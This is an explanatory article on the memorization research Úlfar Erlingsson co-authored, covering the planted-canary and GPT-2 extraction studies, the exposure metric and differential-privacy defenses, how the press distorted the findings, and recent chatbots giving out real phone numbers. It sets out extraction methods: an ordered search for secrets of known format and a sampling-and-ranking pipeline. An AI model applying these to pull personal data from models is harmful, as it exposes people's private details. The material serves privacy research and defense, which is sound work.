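# Úlfar Erlingsson's memorization research in the BAIR blog and the press

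## The two papers, the two blog posts and Erlingsson's part in them

Úlfar Erlingsson is a computer scientist who works on security and privacy. Between 2018 and 2021 he co-authored two papers on a privacy problem in language models, the programs that predict and generate text. These models can memorize parts of their training text, and someone who queries them in the right way can extract those parts. For the earlier paper, the researchers planted random phrases in the training text and tested whether models memorized them. For the later one, they recovered real text, some of it personal, from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

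The public learned of this work largely through two posts on the blog of the Berkeley AI Research lab (BAIR) at the University of California, and through the press coverage and policy debate that followed. Erlingsson wrote neither post, which matters when judging how well these popular accounts match what the researchers measured and conceded.

### Language models, training and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every word or character that could come next, given the text so far. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. After "Mary had a little", a good model of English gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, even though "the" is a very common word, because a noun should come next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or characters. To generate text,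 the program picks a likely next word, appends it and repeats.

The model learns these probabilities from text called training data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers. A small model that Carlini and colleagues built for *The Secret Sharer* had about 600,000 of them, and the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the actual text a low probability. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. One pass through all the data is an epoch, and training often takes several, so a model may process the same sensitive sentence many times.

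*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) explains that the training objective, taken literally, rewards memorization, because a model would get the best possible score on its training data by storing which word follows every passage in it.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. *The Secret Sharer* uses its logarithm, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text. A sentence with a probability of one in 1,024 scores 10, and one with a probability of about one in a million scores 20. The researchers describe this score as how "surprised" the model is. Other authors report perplexity without the logarithm, but in both versions a lower value means that the model gives the text a higher probability.

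Low perplexity alone doesn't show that a model has memorized anything. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English will rate "Mary had a little lamb" as more likely than "correct horse battery staple", even if its training data contained the second phrase but not the first. A fair comparison needs phrases of the same kind, so they planted random phrases, called canaries, in the training data and ranked them against equally random phrases that they had left out.

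### Why memorization is different from overfitting

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Developers check for this by holding back some text and comparing the average loss on it with the average loss on the training data. *The Secret Sharer* includes a classic example, in which the researchers trained a large model on a small dataset. The loss on the held-back text fell at first but began to rise at the 16th epoch, while the loss on the training data kept falling.

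Both papers show that a model can memorize training data without overfitting, contrary to what many people in the field had inferred. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues avoid the word "overfitting" and use "overtraining" to mean training past the point where results on held-back text stop improving. They state that none of their results come from overtraining, and their models memorized rare, random text long before reaching that point. GPT-2 also memorized some passages word for word, although its loss on its training text was only about 10 percent lower than on new text. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text for roughly 12 epochs.

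A model can memorize individual texts without noticeably overfitting, because overfitting is measured by average loss. Suppose a model has an average loss of 3 across a million documents, then memorizes a hundred of them, so that their loss is close to zero. The average falls by about 0.0003, which no developer would notice. The GPT-2 researchers found training examples with abnormally low losses like these, and left the question of why they arise to future work.

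Some memorization is also harmless or even necessary. A model has to retain the spelling of words, and when GPT-2 completes a San Francisco address with a correct zip code, most people would call that knowledge. The papers concern a narrower category, unintended memorization, which in *The Secret Sharer* means the retention of rare training text that does not help the model with its task. Carlini (2020) gives a simple example in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, a post on Google's research blog. If one document happened to repeat "Mary had a little wombat" many times, a model might predict "wombat" instead of "lamb".

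### The order of publication

The earlier paper, by Nicholas Carlini, Chang Liu, Erlingsson, Jernej Kos and Dawn Song, appeared as a preprint in February 2018. It first had a more alarming subtitle, "Measuring unintended neural network memorization & extracting secrets", which *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) uses when citing it. The final version, *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019), was published in August 2019 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, with the subtitle "Evaluating and Testing Unintended Memorization in Neural Networks". Carlini also used that subtitle as the title of his BAIR post of 13 August 2019.

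This account of the two BAIR posts draws on pages that quote or discuss them. One is *Scrambling Memorized Info in GPT-2*, an article from OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes privacy technology. Another is *Thoughts on “Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?”*, a personal blog post from 27 December 2020.

The first paper's BAIR post came eighteen months after its preprint, but the GPT-2 paper's preprint and BAIR post both came out in December 2020. Carlini's post for Google followed the preprint on 15 December, and on 20 December BAIR published "Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?", by Eric Wallace, Florian Tramèr, Matthew Jagielski and Ariel Herbert-Voss. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), the conference version, appeared in August 2021.

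As the story spread, accounts differed in whom they credited. OpenMined attributed the findings to members of BAIR, although only Wallace, among the four people who wrote the 2020 post, gave Berkeley as his affiliation in the paper. VentureBeat's news report that same December correctly credited Google, Apple, Stanford, OpenAI, Berkeley and Northeastern. The report closely followed Carlini's post for Google, including its mention of a wombat, and the researcher it quoted was Carlini.

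### What Erlingsson contributed

Erlingsson came to the subject from computer security. O'Reilly's *Ulfar Erlingsson* (2019), his speaker biography for an October 2019 conference, lists him as a research scientist at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. He had previously led computer security research at Google, worked at Microsoft Research, taught at Reykjavik University, co-founded a security startup and directed privacy protection at the company deCODE genetics.

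Much of his published work at Google was on defenses. Google Research's *Úlfar Erlingsson* page lists a 2017 paper on a training method in which several "teacher" models learn from separate portions of sensitive data and a "student" model learns only from their noisy votes. The paper's abstract includes a warning that a model "may inadvertently and implicitly store some of its training data", which was also the concern behind *The Secret Sharer* a year later.

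The conference record for *The Secret Sharer* lists Erlingsson under Google Brain. It doesn't describe what each author contributed, so it can't be used to identify which ideas or experiments were his.

The GPT-2 paper is much more informative about Erlingsson's part, because Carlini and colleagues ended it with a summary of who did what. Erlingsson was one of six people who proposed extracting training data from GPT-2 as the research question and framed the threat model. A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. Here the attacker can query the model and see the probabilities it assigns, but cannot look inside it. Erlingsson also advised on the security goals with Song and Alina Oprea, and helped to write and edit the text, as did every author except Tom Brown. Carlini and colleagues do not list him for the other tasks, which were defining memorization, writing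 the code that generated and checked candidate passages, reviewing those passages manually, making the figures and running the preliminary experiments.

He is the only one of the twelve authors listed in that paper under Apple, and press reports named Apple among the institutions behind the study solely because of his affiliation. Lacework, a cloud security company, announced in February 2021 that he had joined from Apple as chief architect, six months before the conference version appeared with his old affiliation. According to Contrary Research, he left for Google in January 2024.

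Erlingsson is not an author of either BAIR post. This matters most for the 2020 post, in which Wallace, Tramèr, Jagielski and Herbert-Voss went beyond the measurements to discuss the law and tested how much of a Harry Potter novel GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, could reproduce. Erlingsson may well agree with their arguments, but co-authoring the paper does not commit him to them, and the post is not evidence of his views on copyright or data protection.

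### What he has said in his own name

Erlingsson came closest to stating his own position in a talk at the TensorFlow World conference on 30 October 2019. TensorFlow is Google's toolkit for building machine-learning models. In the abstract for the talk, *TensorFlow Privacy*, Erlingsson (2019) writes that someone evaluating a model can find it hard to tell what it has generalized from its training data and what it has simply memorized, and that the difference can be crucial when the data are sensitive. The talk covered both intended and unintended memorization. As the remedy, he proposed differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any single record. He warned that it was likely to make models slightly less useful.

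He had made much the same case that March, when Google released TensorFlow Privacy, a free library for training models in this way. In *Introducing TensorFlow Privacy*, Radebaugh and Erlingsson (2019) wrote that a model should ideally encode "general patterns rather than facts about specific training examples". During training, the library caps the size of each update to the parameters, so that no single example can have a large effect, and adds random noise to the average of the updates.

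Radebaugh and Erlingsson demonstrated memorization by training two language models on the same financial news articles, one in the standard way and one with differential privacy. Both models gave low perplexity to more than 98 percent of the training sequences, including routine market prose such as "merchant banks were stronger across the board". But only the standard model also scored as likely a long string of unrelated words, the half-Polish sentence "the naczelnik stands too", and "my god and i know i am correct and innocent". All of these were in the training data, and none resembles financial news. Radebaugh and Erlingsson picked these examples by hand, but reported that a full inspection confirmed the pattern. Differential privacy raised overall perplexity from 1.13 to 1.19, and they argued that the increase came mostly from unimportant sentences.

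*TensorFlow Differential Privacy*, a blog post, excerpts an article by James Vincent of The Verge in which Erlingsson is blunter about the method's drawbacks. He says that it makes it "impossible for the system to learn about anything that happens just once", and that masking outliers can remove relevant or interesting data, especially in language. This is a fair description of the intent, but "impossible" is stronger than the mathematics supports in general, because the guarantee varies in strength.

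Erlingsson wrote about those degrees in August 2019 as first author of *That which we call private*. A number called epsilon measures the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller epsilon means a stronger guarantee. An attacker might try to tell which records were in the training data and wrongly flag 5 percent of the records that were not. If epsilon is 1, that attacker can correctly flag at most about 14 percent of the records that were. If epsilon is 10, the formula allows 100 percent, which on paper is no protection.

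Erlingsson and colleagues then tested what happened in practice, using a simple classifier rather than a language model. For one version of the classifier, the best available analysis gave an epsilon of 10, while two cruder methods gave 8,421 and 37,722. An actual attack on it correctly flagged 7.8 percent of the training records, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Epsilon is an upper bound on privacy loss, and the bound can be very loose, so the researchers warned practitioners not to equate it with real-world privacy. They also acknowledged that their attacks were simple, so a low success rate does not prove that a model is private.

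All of these statements date from 2019, before the GPT-2 study. Erlingsson seems to have said little or nothing publicly about that study since, at least under his own name, and his later work covers other topics. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (Erlingsson, 2025) is about attacks that corrupt a program's memory to take control of it. It mentions AI models only briefly, as one of the tools attackers now have.

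## Unintended memorization: the 2019 finding and how it was retold

Carlini and colleagues made each canary for *The Secret Sharer* by filling a template, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, with random digits and adding the sentence to the training data. Learning English does not help a model predict those digits, so a model that assigns them a higher probability than other random digits shows unintended memorization.

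### From rank to exposure

To score a canary, the researchers compare its log-perplexity with that of every other sentence that fits the template. The canary's rank is its position in the list when the likeliest sentence comes first. Exposure puts that rank on a logarithmic scale:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

Here |R| is the number of ways to fill the template. In one example the canary was "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow a billion numbers, so log₂|R| is about 29.9. The trained model gave the planted number a higher probability than any other, so its rank was 1. Since log₂(1) is 0, the exposure was also about 29.9, the highest possible for this template. At rank 1,000 it would have been about 20. Halfway down the list it would have been 1, roughly the exposure of a number that had not been planted.

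If an attacker guesses numbers in order from most to least likely under the model, each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed. Strictly, an exposure of 3 means that one random phrase in eight would be at least as likely as the canary. The researchers sometimes describe exposure incorrectly as a ratio of probabilities, writing, for instance, that a canary with an exposure of 3 is eight times more likely than a random phrase.

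Ranking a billion candidates took about four hours. Ranking every possible credit card number could take a graphics processor 4,100 years, so the researchers usually estimated exposure instead. They scored a sample of random phrases, fitted a smooth curve to the results and used the curve to estimate how many phrases would score better than the canary. These estimates can slightly exceed the formula's maximum.

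### Why the top-ranked number may not appear

The model may not write a canary by default even if the canary ranks first, because the ranking compares complete numbers while the model generates text one character at a time. In the example, "0" was a more likely first digit than the canary's "2", so a program that always picks the most likely next character would start with "0" and would not produce the canary.

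Suppose the model gives "0" a 20 percent chance of being the first digit and "2" a 10 percent chance, and that after "2" it assigns a probability of almost 100 percent to the planted number's other eight digits. The planted number then has a probability of nearly 10 percent. The 100 million numbers beginning with "0" have a combined probability of 20 percent, an average of one in 500 million each.

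In the 2018 preprint, Carlini and colleagues tried a search that kept the 10,000 likeliest partial numbers at each step, but it rarely found the canary because it often discarded the opening digits too early. They succeeded with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. It stores each partial number with its log-perplexity so far and always extends the one with the lowest total. If every partial number beginning with "0" comes to have a higher total than "2", the search goes back to "2". For a highly exposed canary, it examined about 100,000 candidates instead of a billion. It found every canary with an estimated exposure above 33 and none below 31.

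An attacker using this search must know the secret's format and the words around it, and must be able to see the probabilities the model assigns. Carlini and colleagues concede that real services usually return only the most likely output. They describe the algorithm as a way to check that high exposure means extraction is really possible, and say it is poorly suited to real attacks.

### What the small model memorized

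Most of the experiments used the small model from the previous section, which the researchers trained on about 5 MB of financial news. In the best-known experiment, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to the training data once. When they supplied the first few digits, the model completed the rest, even when the program took the most likely character at each step.

The slides for the 2019 conference talk contain a more dramatic version. Carlini and colleagues planted a sentence giving "Nicholas's Social Security Number" as 281-26-5017 and prompted the model with everything before the number. The first completion shown is "disappointed in an", a later one is the garbled "2812hroke a year", and the last is the full planted number. So a canary can become the default output even when the prompt contains none of its digits, but the first example shows that this is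 not guaranteed.

Memorization started early in training. In the preprint, the researchers trained 100 models for a single epoch, each with a different random number planted once in its training data. In 88 cases, the model gave the planted number a higher probability than another random one. In a longer run on a twentieth of the data, exposure was already 3 after one epoch and peaked at the tenth, when the loss on held-back text was lowest. Exposure then fell slightly as the model began to overfit.

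The model was also too small to have stored all its training text. It took up 600 kilobytes when compressed, compared with 1.7 megabytes for the data. Carlini and colleagues could not fully explain why it still memorized a random number. They conjectured that training forces a model to generalize about ordinary prose, but that it can only memorize random digits because they have no pattern.

Whether a secret can be extracted depends heavily on how often it appears. In the preprint, a single canary planted once was extractable 80 percent of the time, but when the researchers planted 100 different canaries once each, they could expect to extract only 1 percent of them. With five copies of each, they could expect to extract all 100. Even this model did not remember every secret it processed, so a story claiming that models do would be wrong.

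The effect also appeared in other kinds of model. Recurrent networks, which process text in sequence, had exposures of 35 to 38. Convolutional networks of the same size, which look at fixed windows of text, had exposures of 18 to 24. Models that processed more examples per training step memorized more. In an English–Vietnamese translation model, a canary planted once had an exposure of 10. Planting it four times raised the exposure to 33, which was high enough to extract it.

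### Real secrets in the Enron emails

Canaries are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets. They used Enron's emails, which a US regulator had released during its investigation of the company. Some employees had sent social security or credit card numbers. The researchers trained a separate small model on each of these employees' emails and tested ten of the numbers. They extracted three (two credit card numbers and one social security number), each in under an hour.

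This is the paper's best evidence that the problem also occurs without planted text. But the researchers could not extract seven of the ten numbers, and some had exposures as low as 10 or 13. The researchers also knew what format to search for, and a model trained on one person's mailbox has far less other text in its training data than a commercial model trained on the mail of millions.

### The commercial test: Smart Compose

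As a commercial example, the researchers used Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. *Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018) introduced the feature on Google's research blog in May 2018, three months after the preprint. A model trained on many people's email and used to suggest text to others could reveal a memorized secret to a stranger.

The result was reassuring. Even a canary that the researchers inserted 10,000 times, much more often than a real secret would normally appear, reached an exposure of only 10. About one random phrase in a thousand would have ranked as high, so the model had clearly retained some trace of the canary, but far too little for anyone to extract it.

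Google also used exposure to build regression tests, which developers rerun whenever they change a system. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) write in *Gmail Smart Compose* that they used the preprint's findings in extensive tests to make sure that "only common phrases used by multiple users are memorized". They give no figures for these tests. They thank Erlingsson, among others, for help and discussions.

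Smart Compose also has a much simpler model for each user, which learns from that person's own sent mail and is meant to memorize some of it. In one example, the shared model completes "Will this work for sm" with "all group", while the personal one suggests "artcompose". The privacy problem described in *The Secret Sharer* arises when one person's text can reach another, so it mainly concerns the shared model.

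### Defenses and their price

Carlini and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting but could still extract the secrets. They tested weight decay (which keeps parameters small), dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), and quantization (which stores parameters less precisely). Removing sensitive text before training is good practice, but filters miss secrets that contain typing errors or appear in unexpected formats.

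Differentially private training did work. The researchers trained the small model with different values of epsilon and compared the results with standard training:

| Training | Epsilon | Loss on new text | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Every model trained with differential privacy had an exposure close to that of a number the researchers had not planted in the training data. They reported that the most useful of these models lost only 10 percent in accuracy, but its epsilon was a billion, which is too large to guarantee any privacy. The strongest guarantee in the table raised the model's loss by 44 percent. Their unoptimized code was also 10 to 100 times slower than standard training.

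The weak settings may well be good enough in practice, since limiting each example's influence and adding noise seems to prevent the model from memorizing a secret that appears only once. But the evidence is a low exposure score, and exposure gives only a lower bound on memorization. In the conference slides, Carlini and colleagues place the real amount of memorization between what a test like exposure detects and the upper bound that differential privacy guarantees.

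### How others retold the paper

The security writer Bruce Schneier covered the preprint early, giving it three sentences on 5 March in *Extracting Secrets from Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier, 2018). He accurately said only that extraction was possible "in some cases". One of his readers, Seth, added the main caveat, that the method seemed to work only for secrets with a known structure. He also doubted that a social security number was much use without a name and date of birth. Another reader said that differential privacy does not help, but the experiments had shown that it does.

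Adrian Colyer (2019) summarized the final paper much more fully on his blog that September. He explains exposure correctly and reports that the Smart Compose canaries were far from extractable. He also includes a result that other summaries leave out. The researchers planted a phrase of eight random words five times in a 500 MB dataset, and the most accurate models reached an exposure of 144, about the maximum for such a phrase.

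Colyer's mistakes mostly make the danger look greater. He quotes the social security test without mentioning that the researchers supplied the first digits, and he opens by inviting readers to imagine typing only "My social security number is". He also calls an exposure of 60 a "perplexity score", although memorization raises exposure and lowers perplexity. When he closes by saying that Smart Compose has checks "to ensure it doesn't leak secrets", he overstates what a regression test can guarantee. He also omits the Enron experiment, the only one with real secrets, which makes the danger look smaller.

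The least reliable retelling is Erick Galinkin's (2020) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that explains AI research to a general audience. The researchers discovered early memorization in the small model trained on financial news, but Galinkin writes that they discovered it by testing Smart Compose. He thus attributes the more alarming finding to a product used by the public, and he never mentions how low the exposure in that product was.

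He also writes that extraction is "quite difficult" when the set of possible secrets is small or exposure is high. Both claims are backwards, since a small set is easier to search and high exposure makes a secret extractable. This looks like a slip, because in the next lines he describes the enormous amount of computation needed to search all credit card numbers and says that the faster search worked when a secret was "highly exposed".

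The end of Galinkin's summary is more misleading. He presents the claim that no good method exists for measuring memorization as the paper's conclusion. In the paper, that claim leads into the next sentence, where Carlini and colleagues offer exposure as such a method. He then asserts that "we cannot prevent memorization", although he has just reported that differential privacy stopped extraction in every case. The institute included his summary in its January 2021 report, *The State of AI Ethics*.

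The idea also circulated among researchers as a joke. In a 2019 cartoon from Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd, predictive text completes a revolutionary's message with the details of a secret meeting. Carlini and colleagues cited the cartoon in the final paper and opened their talk with it. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, a set of slides on language models and privacy, Niloofar Mireshghallah recalls that people used to show the cartoon as a warning and that others would answer "well, it doesn't really happen". According to Mireshghallah, that changed in 2020, when researchers extracted training data from GPT-2.

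Her "for years" is an exaggeration, since the cartoon was then at most two years old. The Enron numbers were real, but the doubters had a point. In *The Secret Sharer*, the researchers had extracted secrets only from models they had trained themselves, and they had not come close to extracting the canaries from the one commercial system they tested.

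## Extraction and personal data: what GPT-2 revealed and what was reported

GPT-2 was a harder target than the models in *The Secret Sharer*. Carlini and colleagues had not trained it or planted anything in its training data. OpenAI had collected that data by following links posted on Reddit and had never released it. The researchers therefore generated a large amount of text with the model and looked for passages copied from the web, since they could not search for a particular secret in a known format.

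### How the researchers found memorized text

The researchers first generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 200 words each, and ranked them by perplexity. The samples with the lowest perplexity included the MIT License, a standard software license, and several hundred copies of a streaming site's user guidelines. These texts probably appeared in the training data many times, so they reveal little about anyone. There were also many false alarms, mostly repetitive passages such as "I love you" over and over, which GPT-2 predicts easily whether or not it has memorized them.

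The researchers then improved both steps. To get more varied text, they generated 200,000 samples in each of three ways. They used the original method for the first set, made the model's choices much more random at the start of each sample for the second, and began each sample with a few words from web pages they had collected themselves for the third.

To find samples that GPT-2 might have memorized, the researchers compared its perplexity on each one with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One such measure was how much zlib, a common compression program, could shrink the text. A phrase repeated a hundred times shrinks to almost nothing, and GPT-2 can predict it easily without having memorized it. But if a passage barely shrinks and GPT-2 still predicts it easily, the model has probably memorized it. The researchers also compared GPT-2 with its own smaller versions, which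 have less capacity to memorize, and compared its perplexity on each passage with its perplexity on a lowercase copy. They ranked the samples in six ways, including by perplexity alone.

The researchers combined three sets of samples with six rankings and picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 in each of the 18 combinations. Four of them divided up these 1,800 candidates and searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI checked the apparent matches against the training data. They found 604 distinct memorized passages. Web prompts combined with the zlib ranking worked best, yielding 67 memorized passages out of 100 candidates. Ranking the more random samples by perplexity alone yielded only 3.

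### Three rates that are easy to confuse

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized passages among the selected candidates | 604 of 1,800 | 33.5% |
| Memorized passages among all samples | at least 604 of 600,000 | at least 0.1% |
| Private individuals' contact details among all samples | at least 16 of 600,000 | at least 0.003% |

The 33.5 percent rate measures how well the researchers picked their candidates, not how much of GPT-2's output is copied. The 0.1 percent rate comes closer to measuring that, but it is "an extremely loose lower bound", as Carlini and colleagues put it, because nobody inspected the other 598,200 samples. The true rate can't be worked out from the 1,800 candidates, since the researchers chose them for looking suspicious.

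Most of the 604 passages were not personal. The largest groups were news (109 passages) and log files and error reports (79). Carlini and colleagues counted 46 passages that named individuals outside the news and 32 that gave contact details, such as phone numbers, addresses and social media accounts. Half of the 32 concerned businesses, which leaves 16 with the details of private individuals, or at least one in every 37,500 samples.

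Readers of the popular accounts could easily assume that all the memorized text was personal information. Schneier (2021), in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2*, writes that researchers had found "all sorts of personal information" in the model, then quotes the BAIR post's figures of 600,000, 1,800 and 604. The figures are right, but he doesn't mention that most of the 604 passages were things like headlines, error logs and licenses.

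The Register's *What happens when your massive text-generating neural net starts spitting out …* (2021) has a similar problem because it follows the 0.1 percent figure with an explanation about leaked personal information and copyrighted material. GPT-2 did reproduce some personal information, but the 0.1 percent figure covers memorized text of every kind.

### One document, many repetitions

Carlini and colleagues defined k-eidetic memorization, named after eidetic (photographic) memory, to describe how rare a memorized passage was. A string meets the definition if some prompt makes the model produce it and it appears in at most k training documents. Memorization is likely to be more worrying when k is smaller. The researchers used only short prompts because a model can repeat a sentence from its prompt without having memorized it.

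The definition counts the documents that contain a string, so a string that appears 300 times on one web page and nowhere else has a k of 1. The paper lists nine random strings that GPT-2 had memorized, each from a single document in which it appeared between 10 and 311 times. Over about 12 epochs of training, the model had processed even the least repeated string roughly 120 times.

Another experiment used a single page that listed many Reddit links, some far more often than others. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link tested that appeared at least 33 times, but none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer. There is no fixed threshold, since ten repetitions were enough for one random string, the researchers' best case, and 17 were too few for two of the links.

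The Register reported that personal information could be extracted even if it "appeared just once in the training data". Carlini had written more carefully in his post for Google that many of the personal details came from a single document, but that in most of these cases the document repeated them. VentureBeat also mentioned the repetition, saying it was "perhaps" why the model had learned such rare text. Carlini's "most" allows for exceptions, so The Register's claim may be true of some passage, but the paper does not document one.

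The paper's abstract makes the mistake easy to make. It lists several kinds of extracted text, including names and phone numbers, and states that each sequence appeared "in just *one* document". It doesn't mention the repetitions, and "each" is too strong because the contact details in the paper's opening example came from "just a few documents" and some of the memorized licenses appeared thousands of times. Schneier reprinted the full abstract without the paper's later explanation.

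### Other changes in the retelling

VentureBeat's report opens by claiming that language models can be prompted to show "sensitive, private information". In their abstract, Carlini and colleagues describe the "personally identifiable information" as "public", and they state that everything they extracted could be found through web searches. They chose GPT-2 partly for this reason, so that the study would do little harm. VentureBeat mentions later in its report that the data were public. Carlini also uses the word "private" in his post, where he warns that a model trained on public data could still reveal "private details".

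Although the researchers describe the data as public, some of the memorized text had since disappeared from its original pages and was by then, in their words, "*primarily* accessible through GPT-2". Deleting a phone number from a website would not remove it from the model.

The Register lists social security numbers among the things that GPT-2 could reveal, but they are not among the categories of memorized text in the paper. Carlini and colleagues mention them only as an example of what extraction attacks can recover in general, and of what earlier researchers had looked for. The Register may have taken them from there, or from the number planted in the 2019 study. The error is serious because a leaked social security number is much more useful to a thief than a business phone number.

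The accounts also differ on consent. According to the paper, the researchers contacted one person, whose partly hidden contact details appear in its first figure, and received permission to use the example. They masked other people's details but did not report contacting those people. Where the paper mentions one person, Carlini's post refers to "individuals whose PII was extracted" (personally identifiable information), and VentureBeat wrote that the researchers had obtained people's "blessing". A reader would conclude that everyone whose details turned up had agreed.

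Carlini's post says the largest GPT-2 memorized 10 times as much as the smallest, a figure VentureBeat repeated. The 2021 paper gives "over 18×". Both figures seem to come from the experiment with Reddit links. The largest model reproduced ten of the links listed in the paper. The smallest reproduced one, and only after the researchers had supplied the random code at the start of the link. A ratio based on so few links, all on the same page, is weak evidence about other text. There is better evidence that larger models memorize more, because they did so in all of the researchers' experiments.

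Some of the alarm came from the paper itself rather than the press. It has a section headed "Extraction Attacks Are a Practical Threat", and its conclusion calls the attacks "practical and efficient". The researchers also expected the problem to get worse as models grew. But they describe their analysis as "a cautionary tale" about training on sensitive data, and GPT-2's training data mostly wasn't sensitive. Jesse Thompson, one of Schneier's readers, asked whether the problem was the data in GPT-2 or the chance that the technique would work on more sensitive data elsewhere, and the researchers were mainly concerned about the second.

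### Does GPT-2 know your phone number?

The BAIR post answers the question in its title with "Most likely not", according to the excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 357*. It then gives an exception, a man it calls Peter W. GPT-2 produced his work address, email, and phone and fax numbers from a short snippet of web text, according to the passage quoted in *Thoughts on “Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?”*.

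He is apparently the person in the paper's first figure, who had shared his details as a contact for a software project. The prompt shown in Carlini's post begins "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg", which someone looking up a particular person would be unlikely to type.

The paper supports the post's answer, although Carlini and colleagues did not test the question directly. They set out to extract whatever they could and chose not to build an attack on specific people. They found 273 memorized passages with web prompts, but could not reliably reproduce even one by using the same prompts again. They could reproduce nearly all of them by supplying all the text before the memorized part, which someone looking for a stranger's number would rarely have.

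A slightly different prompt can bring out much more memorized text. GPT-2 correctly continued "3.14159" with 25 digits of pi, but produced 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". The researchers concluded that their simple prompts had missed most of what the model had memorized.

Ariel Herbert-Voss, who co-wrote both the paper and the BAIR post, later tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 for personal information more directly. The Register reported that the models produced what looked like personal information about 20 percent of the time, that the digits were valid about 10 percent of the time, and that attempts to get a specific person's phone number succeeded about 1 percent of the time.

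The Register's wording makes it sound as if a fifth of the models' output contained apparent personal information. In the tweet embedded in the article, Herbert-Voss limits the 20 percent to cases "when you directly query the model" and calls the results preliminary. The 1 percent figure is the most relevant to the BAIR post's question, and it is consistent with the post's answer, "most likely not". But The Register doesn't report whose numbers Herbert-Voss tried to get. If they belonged to people with many web pages about them, the rate for an ordinary person would be lower.

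A valid phone number is not necessarily a memorized one. Hilary Mason, who co-founded a company that makes text-based games, told The Register about a crime story GPT-2 had written for her. It ended with a phone number for a police department in Oregon, but the number actually belonged to a community center. Mason thought the model had memorized it. When she asked for numbers with a Boston area code, however, most of those it listed were inactive, and she attributed the results to a mix of memorization and invention.

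The Register then said there was only "a tiny chance" of a model producing a real number by accident. That is hard to reconcile with Mason's test. Phone companies have assigned many of the possible numbers in a large city's area code, so a model that fills in random digits will sometimes produce a valid number. A 10 percent rate of valid numbers could therefore arise without memorization. The Register was right that checking the training data would settle whether any particular number was memorized.

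### OpenAI's filter and the incident record

The Register's main news was that OpenAI was building a filter for GPT-3, a model it was preparing to sell as a service. Unnamed sources said the filter would inspect the model's output and replace anything that might be a real phone number with an obvious fake, such as 111-111-1111. Addresses would be harder to catch because their format varies so much. OpenAI declined to comment on the record.

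The sources also said the project had been under way for more than a year. If so, OpenAI started it before the GPT-2 preprint came out in December 2020 and was not responding to the publicity. The company may still have known about the problem from its own staff, since two of the paper's authors worked there.

A filter of this kind hides memorized data without removing it from the model. Carlini and colleagues had concentrated on earlier steps, such as filtering personal information out of the training data and removing duplicate documents and repeated passages within documents. The Register reported an objection to filtering out personal information, that a model may need to process names and addresses in context to learn how people use them. The researchers regarded filtering the training data as only a first line of defense.

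The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near-harms from AI, lists the episode as incident 357. Its summary is accurate and does not mention social security numbers, even though The Register's article is one of its three sources, along with the paper and the BAIR post.

The entry gives the incident date as 14 February 2019, the day OpenAI announced GPT-2 and almost two years before the researchers published their findings. It also lists people in the training data among those allegedly harmed. None of the three sources describes anyone being harmed, and The Register called the risk at the time low, so the entry is best read as a record of a demonstrated weakness.

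### Chatbots and real phone numbers

In 2023, a team that included several of the GPT-2 researchers extracted training text, some of it personal, from ChatGPT. This showed that the problem affected a widely used commercial product as well as an old research model.

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Her article covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). It included the case of a software developer in Israel who received customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number.

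Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, describes Guo's article and reports the assumption that the numbers come from training data. His own test suggests a different cause. ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years and an old address. Both were in a PDF of a public records request he made in 2016, and he describes the chatbot as doing a search. GPT-2 had no web access, so it could produce only what it had memorized or made up. A current chatbot can copy a number from a page it looks up, and removing the number from the training data would not prevent that.

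When Novak asked for another number, this time in California, ChatGPT gave him one that belonged to a different Matt Novak. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give out his number. Their refusals show that developers had made the models decline such requests, but the models may still have memorized the number. Such refusals also do little to protect someone like the Israeli developer, whose callers had presumably asked for a company's number rather than his.

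Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono …*, reports a more recent case that is harder to explain. Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight misdirected messages or calls between August and October 2026. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, another asked about laser treatment, and a man was looking for a used mountain bike. Where Fernando could find out, the number had mostly come from Gemini Flash, one of Google's models. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian cook looking for work at a restaurant.

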